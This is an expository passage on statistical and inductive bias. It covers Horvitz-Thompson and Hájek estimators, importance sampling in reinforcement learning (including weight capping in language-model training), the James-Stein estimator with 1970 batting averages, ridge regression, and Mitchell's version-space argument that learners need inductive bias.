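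### The owner's assumption

Sambo could weigh 4 tonnes whether he is average for the herd or its smallest member. The owner gets from 4 tonnes to 200 by assuming that Sambo's weight is the herd's average. With that assumption, the estimate follows by deduction, so the assumption is an inductive bias in Mitchell's later sense. It rests on old records and the trainer's opinion, which are evidence from outside the sample.

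If Sambo weighs less than the average elephant in the herd, the owner's estimate is too low by 50 times the difference. In the example, Sambo is 0.2 tonnes below average, so the estimate is 10 tonnes too low. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator requires no assumptions about the herd and would be right on average even if Jumbo weighed a thousand tonnes. The owner doesn't need that guarantee because he already knows that no elephant weighs that much.

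### A probability of minus one

Basu designed his sampling plan to be silly, but Hardy's *An Illuminating Counterexample* repeats an older example that has no such plan. Suppose calls reach a switchboard at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the operator counts X calls in one hour. X has a Poisson distribution, so the probability of x calls is λˣe^(−λ)/x!. The operator wants to estimate the probability that no calls will arrive in the next two hours, which is e^(−2λ).

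Let δ(x) be the estimate after x calls. For δ to be unbiased, its average must equal e^(−2λ) for every λ:

Σ δ(x) λˣe^(−λ)/x! = e^(−2λ)

Multiplying both sides by e^λ, and writing the right side as a power series, gives:

Σ δ(x) λˣ/x! = e^(−λ) = Σ (−1)ˣ λˣ/x!

Two power series that agree for every λ must have the same coefficients, so δ(x) = (−1)ˣ is the only unbiased estimator. It estimates the probability that the next two hours will be silent as −1 after an hour with three calls, and as 1 after an hour with 200.

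Hardy compares this with e^(−2X), which replaces λ with the observed count. The errors of both follow from a standard formula for the Poisson distribution, E[s^X] = e^(λ(s−1)). The unbiased estimator, (−1)^X, always squares to 1, so its mean squared error is 1 − e^(−4λ). When λ = 1, that error is 0.98, while the true value of e^(−2λ) is 0.135. The table adds two cruder rules.

| Estimator at λ = 1 | Average estimate | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
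|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1)^X | 0.135 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (−1)^X, with 0 in place of −1 | 0.568 | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.432 |
| e^(−2X) | 0.421 | 0.082 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 |

Replacing −1 with 0 cuts the error by more than half, using only the knowledge that a probability cannot be negative. This change can only help, since 0 is closer than −1 to every possible true value. But it makes the estimator biased, because the negative estimates were needed to balance the ones that were too high.

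The estimator e^(−2X) is a clear improvement on (−1)^X, though at λ = 1 its average is about three times the true value. At that λ it still does worse than a rule that ignores the data and always answers 0.5, because one hour of calls gives little information about the probability of two hours without a call.

With more data, the unbiased estimator becomes sensible. If the operator counts S calls in ten hours, the same argument gives 0.8^S as the unbiased estimator, which always lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 its mean squared error is 0.0090, compared with 0.0111 for the biased estimator e^(−2S/10). The example is therefore a good argument against always insisting on unbiasedness, but it gives little reason to prefer biased estimators in general.

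### The survey statisticians' reply

Survey statisticians can fairly reply to Basu that the circus plan was terrible. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is y/p, the chosen elephant's weight divided by its chance of selection, so it is steady when those chances are proportional to weight. The circus plan instead gave one 4-tonne elephant 4,851 times the chance of another 4-tonne elephant.

A better plan uses the owner's records. Suppose the statistician selects each elephant with probability x/200, where x is its old weight in tonnes and 200 is the old total. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is then 200y/x. In the example herd, this gives 200 tonnes for Sambo, 215 for a 3-tonne elephant and 209 for a 5-tonne one. The estimate is still unbiased, and its typical error is 3 tonnes, much smaller than the owner's 11.

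This plan uses the same records as the owner's rule, but to set the selection probabilities. If the records were badly out of date, the estimates would scatter more widely but still average to the true value. Many survey statisticians value this protection because they control the random draw but not the population. *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) notes that they often complain that models treating units as "independent and identically distributed" ignore the sampling design.

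The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek gave a different reply, which works even with the circus plan. As Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, recount, he recommended combining the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with a second quantity whose total is already known, such as the old weights:

estimate = (known total of x) × (Σ yᵢ/pᵢ) / (Σ xᵢ/pᵢ)

The sums run over the sampled elephants. This is a ratio estimator. In *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, Brewer traces the idea to the old Rule of Three, by which AB = CD gives D = AB/C. When the sample is a single elephant, p cancels and leaves 200y/x. For Sambo, whose old weight was exactly average, the result is 50y.

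If there are no records at all, the statistician can set x to 1 for every elephant. The known total is then just the number of elephants, 50, and the result is what statisticians now call the Hájek estimator:

50 × (y/p) / (1/p) = 50y

This is the owner's answer again, for Sambo and for any other elephant. The table compares the rules on the example herd.

| Rule | Probability of selection | Statistical bias (tonnes) | Typical error (tonnes) |
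|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz-Thompson | Circus plan | 0 | 2,104 |
| Old total plus the change in weight × 1/p | Circus plan | 0 | 99 |
| Hájek, identical to the owner's 50y | Circus plan | −9.9 | 11.1 |
| Ratio estimator with old weights | Circus plan | −9.9 | 10.0 |
| Horvitz-Thompson | Proportional to old weight | 0 | 3.0 |

The Hájek estimator and the owner's rule agree only because the sample is so small. Suppose a poll is four times as likely to reach an old person as a young one. The owner would multiply the plain average of the answers by the size of the population, which gives the old too much influence however many people the poll reaches. The Hájek estimator gives each young person's answer four times the weight of an old person's, which corrects the imbalance as the sample grows. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) states that if the survey selects people independently, the statistical bias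 of the Hájek estimator shrinks in proportion to one over the expected sample size.

The Hájek estimator often has the smaller error, but not always. If every elephant weighed the same, it would be right in every sample, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would change with the selection probabilities. If the elephants' weights were exactly proportional to those probabilities, a Horvitz-Thompson estimate from one elephant would be right and the Hájek estimate would not. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) warns that dividing by the sum of the inverse-probability weights usually lowers the variance but can raise it. An estimator can be unbiased without any assumption about the population, but whether its error is small depends on how the values relate to the selection probabilities.

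Datta and Polson simulated a less extreme problem. They estimated the average success rate of 1,000 groups from 100 draws. The chance of seeing a drawn result ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the group. With success rates between 0.6 and 0.9, the mean squared error was 0.031 for Horvitz-Thompson and 0.007 for Hájek. With rates between 0.1 and 0.4, the errors were 0.012 and 0.007. Horvitz-Thompson does worse at higher rates because the error it gets from random variation in the total weight grows with the size of the values.

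Li's estimator did better than both, with an error below 0.004 in each case. It drops the weights and takes nearly the plain average of the visible results. That works if a group's success rate is unrelated to its chance of being visible, as in these simulations. Datta and Polson then made groups with higher success rates more likely to be visible, with a true average of 0.5. By their formula, Li's estimator then converges to about 0.55, while the two weighted estimators still converge to 0.5.

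### Judging one policy from another's trials

Reinforcement learning, which trains programs through trial and reward, uses the same two estimators under other names. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, an episode is one complete trial, and the return is the total reward collected in an episode. Engineers often want to know how well a target policy would perform but have episodes only from a different policy, called the behavior policy. The behavior policy must have some chance of taking every action the target policy would take, just as every elephant needed some chance of being selected.

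For each episode, they compute a ratio ρ. At every decision they divide the target policy's probability of the action by the behavior policy's probability of it, and they multiply the results together. A ratio of 10 means that the episode was ten times as likely under the target policy. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a standard textbook, defines two estimators in its chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*. For n episodes that start from the same state, with returns G₁ to Gₙ:

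ordinary importance sampling = (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / n

weighted importance sampling = (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

Ordinary importance sampling corresponds to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and is unbiased for the same reason. In the expectation, an episode's probability under the behavior policy cancels the denominator of its importance ratio, leaving its probability under the target policy. Weighted importance sampling corresponds to the Hájek estimator.

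After one episode, the ratio in the weighted estimator cancels, and the estimate is just the return. On average, this return equals the value of the behavior policy rather than the target policy, so the estimator is statistically biased. It is still consistent, because as n grows, the average of ρG approaches the target policy's value and the average of ρ approaches 1, so their quotient approaches the target policy's value.

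With a ratio of 10, the ordinary estimate after one episode is ten times the return, even though the episode was typical of the target policy. The weighted estimate is an average of observed returns, so it always lies within their range.

Sutton and Barto compared the two estimators in blackjack. The player holds an ace and a two, the dealer shows a two, and the behavior policy takes a card or stops with equal probability. The target policy stops only on 20 or 21. They played a hundred million games with the target policy and found that its true value from this position is about −0.277. They then ran each estimator 100 times, for 10,000 games per run. Both were close to the true value after about 1,000 games, but the weighted estimator had a much smaller error early on. The worst possible return in a game is −1, but every choice that agrees with the target policy doubles the ratio, so a lost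 game with three such choices counts as −8 in the ordinary average.

Their second experiment has one state and two actions. Going right ends the episode with no reward. Going left returns to the same state with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends the episode with a reward of 1. The target policy always goes left, so its value is exactly 1. The behavior policy picks each direction half the time.

An episode that goes left k times and earns the reward has a ratio of 2ᵏ and a probability of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ / 2ᵏ. The average of the scaled return is therefore:

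Σ 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = 1

This is correct, but the average of its square is:

Σ 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ × 2ᵏ = 0.2 × (1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + …)

This sum is infinite, and so is the variance. Sutton and Barto ran the ordinary estimator ten times, and it had not settled at 1 even after millions of episodes.

This resembles the elephant example, where Sambo is picked 99% of the time. Episodes that go left more than 20 times and then earn the reward account for 12% of the expected value, but they occur only about once in 95 million episodes. A run of a million episodes will almost certainly include none of them, so its average will be too low. If one does occur, it adds at least two million to the sum. The average eventually converges to 1 because its expected value is finite, but no realistic amount of data is enough.

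Every episode that agrees with the target policy has a return of 1, so the weighted estimator gives exactly 1 from the first rewarded episode onward. Before then it gives 0. About one episode in eleven earns the reward, so the estimator's average is 0.61 after ten episodes and 0.9999 after a hundred. The example suits this estimator unusually well, because it is like a herd in which every elephant weighs the same.

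Results are less one-sided when returns vary. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) tests estimators of how well a system would rank items for its users. In one condition, dividing by the sum of the weights raised an estimator's squared statistical bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 314 to 6.5. In another, where the weights were less extreme, the same change reduced the mean squared error only from 1.51 to 1.36.

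### Capped weights in training language models

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. The model's policy is its set of probabilities for the next token, or piece of a word. Many systems use one program to write the answers and another to update the model. Small numerical differences give the two programs different probabilities for the same token, so the answers come from a slightly different policy from the one being updated.

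The correction is to weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact ratio gives an unbiased update for the paper's token-level target, but a few very large ratios make the update erratic. In one model trained for the paper, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the weights.

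A common remedy is to cap every ratio at a fixed number, such as 2. This introduces statistical bias, mostly on low-probability tokens, where small numerical differences change the ratio most. Yu and colleagues use a cap that depends on the token's probability p, roughly 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which gives 1.23 for a token with probability 0.9 and 3.07 for one with probability 0.1. They trained three models with each method and measured average accuracy on five sets of math problems, repeating each training run three times.

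| Weights | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact ratio (unbiased) | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Cap that depends on p | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The fixed cap's average was about half a percentage point higher than the exact ratio's on two models and about one point lower on the third, but each average came from only three training runs. The cap that depends on p had the highest average on all three models.

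Leaving out the weights can also be harmless when the two policies are close. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. They made two updates from each batch of answers, so the second update used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Setting the weights to 1 biased the updates but barely affected the stability of training. Training became unstable when they removed clipping, a separate rule that ignores tokens whose probabilities have already moved too far.

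A badly placed cap can be much worse than no correction. Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap on the Qwen1.5 model to 1.13, so that it affected about as many tokens as their own cap. Average accuracy fell to 8.9%, from 28.9% before this training.

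## Eighteen batting averages: pulling estimates toward a common value

The circus owner's rule would have failed if Sambo had been far from average. Most biased estimators carry a similar risk, because they beat an unbiased one only if some assumption is roughly true. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that a biased estimator can avoid this risk when it estimates at least three quantities at once. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a simple formula that does so by pulling the estimates toward values chosen in advance. Its total expected squared error is lower than that of the unbiased estimates, whatever the true values are.

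### The 1970 baseball season

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on baseball. A player's batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats, or official turns at batting. They took 18 major league players who had 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season and predicted each one's average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because they expected an unusually good hitter to make the test harder for Stein's method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

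If a player's chance of a hit stays the same all season, his early average is an unbiased estimate of it, but a very noisy one. The James-Stein estimate starts from the early average of the whole group, .265, and keeps only a fraction c of each player's distance from it:

estimate = .265 + c × (early average − .265)

c = 1 − (18 − 3)σ²/S

Here σ² is the variance of an average over 45 at-bats, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the 18 early averages from .265. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets σ² to .265 × .735/45, or 0.00433. S is 0.0824, so c = 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.212. Each player keeps about a fifth of his distance from the group:

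Clemente: .265 + 0.212 × (.400 − .265) = .294

Munson: .265 + 0.212 × (.178 − .265) = .247

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James-Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .270 | .263 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Across all 18 players, the total squared error is 0.0755 for the early averages and 0.0214 for the James-Stein estimates, a 72% reduction. The typical error falls from 65 points to 34, where a point is .001. Efron and Morris calculated the errors on a transformed scale that gives every player's average a variance close to 1. Their totals were 17.56 and 5.01, and the James-Stein estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. At a meeting in 1972, the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods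 would save no more than ten percent in practical situations.

Most of the improvement comes from the group average. Predicting .265 for every player gives a total squared error of 0.0243. The players differed so little in ability that a player's own 45 at-bats could add only a little information beyond the group average.

### The theorem

The baseball result could have been luck, but the theorem behind it does not depend on any particular data. Suppose X₁ to X_k are independent measurements, each normally distributed around its own unknown mean θᵢ, with the same known variance σ². Someone fixes a target tᵢ for each mean before seeing the data. With S now standing for the sum of the squared distances (Xᵢ − tᵢ)², the James-Stein estimate of θᵢ is:

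tᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)σ²/S) × (Xᵢ − tᵢ)

If k is at least 3, the expected total squared error is less than kσ², the total for the unbiased estimates Xᵢ, whatever the true means are. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) emphasize in *Reversing the Stein Effect* that this holds however far the targets are from the truth. With one or two means, any estimator that has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements for some true means has a higher one for others.

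In the baseball example, the target was estimated from the data as the mean of the eighteen players' batting averages. Estimating it uses one degree of freedom, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the theorem requires at least four means. The theorem applies only approximately here, because batting averages are not exactly normal and their variance was also estimated.

The proof is short. Set σ² to 1 and every target to zero, and write eᵢ for the estimate of θᵢ. Then:

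(eᵢ − θᵢ)² = (Xᵢ − eᵢ)² − (Xᵢ − θᵢ)² + 2(eᵢ − θᵢ)(Xᵢ − θᵢ)

Now add up over the k means and take expectations. The first term measures how far the formula moves the estimates, and its total is (k − 2)²/S. The second has an expected total of k. For normal data, the expected value of (eᵢ − θᵢ)(Xᵢ − θᵢ) equals the average rate at which eᵢ changes with Xᵢ, and these rates add up to k − (k − 2)²/S. Putting the three together:

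expected total error = E[(k − 2)²/S − k + 2k − 2(k − 2)²/S] = k − (k − 2)² E[1/S]

S is always positive, so the result is below k.

### Why the pull helps

Random noise tends to push a set of measurements away from any fixed point. The 18 true averages can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in 18-dimensional space, and noise moves the observed point away from it in a random direction. One direction leads straight to the target. The other 17 run at right angles to it, and a step along any of them increases the distance. On average, S exceeds the squared distance from the target to the true point by kσ². Perlman and Chaudhuri show that the measurements are more likely than not to be farther from the target than the true point is, and that this becomes nearly certain as the number of means grows.

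The same thing happens in the baseball data, where the early averages run from .156 to .400 but the averages for the rest of the season run only from .200 to .346. The sum of squared distances from .265 is 0.0824 for the early averages and 0.0243 for the later ones. Pulling the early averages toward .265 removes some of the spread that noise added.

This explains why some pull would help, and having S in the denominator explains why a bad target does no harm. If the targets are far from the true means, S is large, and the formula hardly moves the estimates. A rule with a constant pull lacks this protection. The table compares the two for 18 means, in units of σ². The James-Stein column uses Efron and Morris's bound, 18 − 16²/(16 + D), where D is the total squared distance between the true means and their targets. The real error is slightly lower except in the first row, where it is exactly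 2.

| Distance of each true mean from its target | Unbiased estimates | Always moving halfway to the target | James-Stein, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 1σ | 18 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 2σ | 18 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| 5σ | 18 | 117 | 17.5 |
| 10σ | 18 | 454.5 | 17.9 |

With perfect targets, the error falls by eight ninths. When each target is off by ten standard deviations, the error still falls, but by less than one percent.

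The James-Stein formula can be improved too. If S is very small, the multiplier becomes negative and moves the estimates past the target. Stopping them at the target instead always lowers the expected error. Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, construct a class of estimators that beat it.

### Choosing the target

Both kinds of bias are present here. Choosing the group average as the target is an inductive bias, because the early hits alone do not imply that the players are alike, and someone else could choose another target. Pulling the estimates toward that target then causes statistical bias, which varies by player. If c is treated as fixed at 0.212, the estimate for a player whose true average is .265 has no statistical bias, while the estimate for Clemente, whose true average is .346, is 64 points too low on average.

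This inductive bias is relative, because enough evidence can override it. With 450 at-bats per player instead of 45, σ² would be a tenth as large, and the formula would remove about 20% of each player's distance from the group instead of 79%.

Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, show how arbitrary the assumption can be. The theorem applies equally if a statistician records some players' hits and other players' outs. Suppose the statistician records Clemente's rate of outs, .600, and the other 17 players' batting averages. The group average becomes .277, and the formula, with σ² unchanged, pulls Clemente's rate of outs down to .479, which means a batting average of .521. That estimate is absurd, and much worse than his raw .400. Yet the total squared error for the 18 players is 0.068, still below the 0.0755 of the raw averages. The odd coding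 makes S larger, which weakens the pull, and the other players' estimates together improve slightly more than Clemente's worsens.

Vassend and colleagues conclude that introducing some bias matters more than which bias it is. This is true of whether the expected total error falls, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the bias chosen. The sensible coding removed 72% of the error, and the absurd one removed 10%. The theorem guarantees some expected reduction without any knowledge of baseball, but a large reduction requires a target close to the truth.

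Even the guarantee can disappear if the target depends on the data. Perlman and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a lost starship whose position is a noisy measurement of a space station's. The crew members propose as targets their home planets, which are scattered evenly around the ship. Pulling the estimate toward a randomly chosen planet moves it farther from the station more often than not, because the choice adds noise and no information. The group average in the baseball example is also computed from the data, but it varies much less than any single player's average.

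### Single players and the total

The guarantee covers only the sum of the errors. Efron and Morris calculate that with k players, the expected squared error for one player can be as much as k/4 times that of his raw average, or 4.5 times for 18 players. The textbook chapter gives a milder example, a simulation with nine means between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth at 4.00. Pulling the estimates toward zero reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine means, but the average squared error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

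This matters more to a pitcher about to face Clemente than to someone forecasting a whole league, who cares about the total error. A forecaster who already knows that Clemente is exceptional can leave him out of the group. Another remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move. With a limit of one standard deviation, Clemente's estimate is .334 instead of .294, and the textbook chapter reports that the limit loses only about 10% of the overall advantage.

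Outliers matter more in genetics, where they are often what researchers are looking for. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) uses a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy men. The James-Stein formula multiplies every measured difference by 0.224, so a gene with a measured difference of 4 gets an estimate of 0.90. A more flexible method, which can adapt to data in which most genes show no difference and a few show a large one, gives the same gene an estimate of 2.56. Both methods shrink estimates toward zero, but they are based on different assumptions about how the true values are spread.

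In other applications, the individual estimates are only an intermediate step. When engineers train a language model on problems with checkable answers, they compare each answer's reward with a baseline, an estimate of the model's average reward on that problem. A baseline that does not depend on the answer being scored leaves the training update correct on average, even if the baseline has statistical bias. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used only four answers per problem in their main mathematics experiments, so the usual baselines were noisy. They pulled each problem's average toward that of the whole batch, leaving out the answer being scored. The updates became less variable and remained unbiased, even though the baselines were biased.

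The theorem also does not help when there is only one quantity to estimate. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) uses earlier experiments to improve the estimate of a single new effect, and notes that the usual James-Stein results do not apply in that case.

### Ridge regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each of several measurements by a coefficient and adding the results. The standard method, least squares, picks the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error on the data. These coefficients are unbiased if the linear model is correct, but they can vary greatly from sample to sample when two measurements nearly duplicate each other. The data then determine the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than their difference.

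Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed a method that pulls the coefficients toward zero. It minimizes:

total squared error on the data + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

A larger λ gives a stronger pull. Hoerl and Kennard prove that as λ rises from zero, the variance of the coefficients falls and their squared statistical bias grows. They also prove that a small enough positive λ always gives a lower mean squared error than least squares.

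The table applies Hoerl and Kennard's error formula with λ = 0.1 to an example with two measurements. Their correlation is 0.95, each is scaled so that its squares add up to 1, and the noise has variance 1.

| True coefficients | Least squares error | Ridge variance | Ridge squared statistical bias | Ridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 2.7 |
| 2 and 0 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
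| 11 and −9 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 88.9 | 91.6 |

Ridge regression shrinks estimates as James-Stein does, with zero as the target. But a fixed λ is like the rule that always moves halfway, in that it does very well if the true coefficients are small and badly if they are large. A helpful λ exists even in the last row, where any value below 0.005 is certain to beat least squares, but finding it requires knowing roughly how large the coefficients are. According to Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression*, there is no consensus on how best to estimate the ideal value. Hoerl and Kennard accepted that using the method means assuming some limit on the coefficients, which a prior centered on zero can also express.

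### Why the statistical bias cannot simply be subtracted

If shrinkage makes an estimate too low or too high on average, it might seem possible to estimate that bias and subtract it, keeping the low variance. The simplest case shows what goes wrong. Let X be an unbiased estimate of θ with variance σ², and let the shrunken estimate be aX, with a between 0 and 1. Its variance is a²σ², and its statistical bias is aθ − θ, or (a − 1)θ. Nobody knows θ, but (a − 1)X is an unbiased estimate of this bias. Subtracting it gives:

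aX − (a − 1)X = X

The correction restores the original estimate and all of its variance. The estimate of the bias was right on average, but it contained the same noise that the shrinkage removed.

Such a correction can be very misleading, as it is for Munson. The formula raised his average from .178 to .247, so the estimated bias is +69 points. But if his average for the rest of the season, .316, was his true ability, the actual statistical bias was about −40 points. He was so unlucky early in the season that the estimated bias has the wrong sign, and subtracting it returns the estimate to .178.

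We can partly correct the bias by shrinking its estimate by the same factor a before subtracting it. This gives a(2 − a)X, so a multiplier of 0.5 becomes 0.75 after one round and 0.875 after two. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008) applies this procedure to curves fitted to noisy data and finds that each round lowers the statistical bias and raises the variance. The user still has to decide how many rounds to run, which is the original problem of how much to shrink.

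Correcting the bias works when it can be found without adding much noise, as with the longest wait for a bus. New data can help too. If Y is a second, independent unbiased estimate of θ, using it to estimate the bias of aX and subtracting that estimate gives aX + (1 − a)Y, which is unbiased but is only a weighted average of the two measurements.

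## A learner with no preferences cannot generalize

In a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without inductive bias can only repeat its training examples. Such a learner has no default prediction for cases it has never seen, whereas a statistician who chooses not to shrink eighteen batting averages can still use the averages themselves as estimates.

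### Thirty-two kinds of email

Mitchell's example has five features with two possible values each. They could record whether an email contains a link, mentions money, has an attachment, comes from a stranger and arrived at night. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, each email becomes a string such as 11010, and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible strings, or instances.

A concept is a set of instances, here the kinds of email that are spam. If emails with the same string always have the same label, each of the 32 instances is either in the concept or outside it, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible concepts.

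A learner restricted to conjunctions considers only "and" rules, such as "contains a link and mentions money". For each of the five features, a conjunction requires a yes, requires a no or leaves the feature out, so there are 3⁵ = 243 conjunctions, about one in 18 million of the possible concepts.

The version space is the set of concepts in the learner's hypothesis space that agree with every example so far. Mitchell introduced the idea in *Version Spaces* (1977) with a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy by eliminating candidates that conflicted with the data. The table shows a learner that considers only conjunctions and one that considers every concept as each works through the same four emails.

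| Example | Spam? | Conjunctions that still fit | Concepts of any kind that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 243 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 11010 | yes | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 11101 | yes | 4 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 01010 | no | 2 | 536,870,912 |
| 10001 | no | 1 | 268,435,456 |

The two spam emails differ in their last three features, so a conjunction that covers both can mention only the link and the money. The third email eliminates the rules that don't require a link. The fourth eliminates "contains a link", which leaves only "contains a link and mentions money". This rule classifies all 28 unseen instances, 6 as spam and 22 as not spam.

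The other learner still has 268,435,456 concepts, which give it no basis for labeling any of the 28 unseen instances. For any unseen instance x, we can pair each concept in the version space with the concept that differs from it only at x. Since x is not one of the examples, changing its label cannot cause a conflict with them, so both concepts are in the version space. Exactly one of the two labels x as spam, so x is spam in exactly half of the concepts that fit the data. This is still true after 31 examples, when the two remaining concepts disagree about the last instance.

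The concepts consistent with the training data split evenly on any unseen instance, so the learner can only look up the labels it has already seen. If it picked one of these concepts, whatever determined the choice would be an inductive bias by Mitchell's definition. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) conclude in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that without bias a learner does no better than random guessing on unseen instances.

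### Choosing the right restriction

Utgoff and Mitchell call a bias strong if it leaves few hypotheses, and appropriate to the extent that it leads to correct inferences. Restricting a learner to 243 concepts drawn at random would be as strong a bias as restricting it to the conjunctions. But if the true rule is "contains a link and mentions money", the chance that the random list includes it is about one in 18 million.

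The conjunctions fail if the true rule is "contains a link or mentions money". All four emails in the table would then be spam, and the only conjunction that covers them is the empty one, which calls every email spam. The version space becomes empty as soon as a legitimate email arrives.

The textbook site ArtInt notes that people sometimes call the version-space procedure "unbiased" because it adds no preference beyond the choice of language. By Mitchell's definition, that choice is a bias, and here it made the correct rule impossible to learn.

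If the labels are correct, an empty version space proves that the language is inadequate. Utgoff and Mitchell wanted programs to respond by adding new terms. In their example, a program learns when a certain method works for integrating powers of the cosine. The method works for the fifth and seventh powers, but the program's language has no term for "odd". Adding the term "5 or 7" would fit the examples but leave the ninth power, and every other new case, undecided. Analyzing why the method worked produces the term "odd integer", which also fits the examples and extends to new cases such as the ninth power.

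A learner can also keep every concept available and rank them, which is a relative inductive bias. The vote tied because all the concepts counted equally, not because they were all allowed. After the four emails in the table, a learner that tries conjunctions first, and longer rules only when no conjunction fits, would give the same answer as before. It could also later learn "contains a link or mentions money". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends the same approach, combining a flexible hypothesis space with a preference for simpler solutions, under the name "soft inductive biases".

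### Statistical bias in a learner with no inductive bias

A learner with no inductive bias can still have statistical bias, as an illustrative calculation shows.

Score spam as 1 and other email as 0. The training set is a random 16 of the 32 instances. The learner repeats the label of any instance in the training set and answers 1/2 for the rest, in line with the tied vote. Now fix one spam instance and imagine many training sets. Half of them include it, so the average prediction is:

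½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

For a spam instance, the true value is 1 and the average prediction is 3/4, so the statistical bias is −1/4. For an instance that is not spam, the average prediction is 1/4 and the statistical bias is +1/4. The average prediction is off by 1/4 at every instance, whatever the concept. Answering 1/2 whenever the label is missing pulls the average prediction toward the middle, as a shrinkage target does.

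A different lookup rule removes this statistical bias by predicting 2 for spam instances in the training set and 0 for everything else. Its average prediction is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 for a spam instance and 0 for any other, so it is statistically unbiased for all 4,294,967,296 concepts. The 2 is the spam label, 1, divided by the instance's ½ chance of being in the training set, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

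This rule never generalizes, because it outputs 0 for every unseen instance, whatever the training examples were. It is also wrong on instances it has seen, since it outputs 2 where the training set gives the label as 1. The table compares it with the first learner and with a third rule, explained below.

| Rule | Answer if seen | Answer if unseen | Statistical bias | Squared error, spam instance | Squared error, other instance |
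|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup | the label | 1/2 | 1/4 toward the middle | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Doubled lookup | 2 × the label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled lookup around 1/2 | 2 × the label − 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At a spam instance, the plain lookup is exactly right half the time and off by 1/2 otherwise, so its mean squared error is 1/8. The doubled lookup is always off by 1, too high half the time and too low the other half, so its mean squared error is 1. It has no error on other instances, so if fewer than 4 of the 32 instances are spam, its error over all of them is lower than the plain lookup's. That advantage is luck, because its default answer of 0 happens to suit a concept with little spam. The third rule has the same default as the plain lookup, 1/2. To be statistically unbiased, it has to answer 3/2 or −1/2 for instances whose labels the learner knows, which doubles the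 mean squared error at every instance.

A statistically unbiased rule can still generalize. Suppose the conjunction learner guesses the label of an instance from 15 other training examples, leaving one out at random when there are 16. Call its guess G. The new rule answers G if the instance is unseen, and 2 × the label − G if it is seen. G has the same average in both cases, so it cancels:

½ × (2 × label − average of G) + ½ × (average of G) = label

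The rule is statistically unbiased for every concept, including those that no conjunction describes, and it has the full inductive bias of the conjunction learner. Its mean squared error equals G's, which is small if spam follows a conjunction. However, using G for unseen instances and the plain label for seen ones would halve the error, but would introduce some statistical bias wherever G is wrong on average.

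### The no-free-lunch theorems

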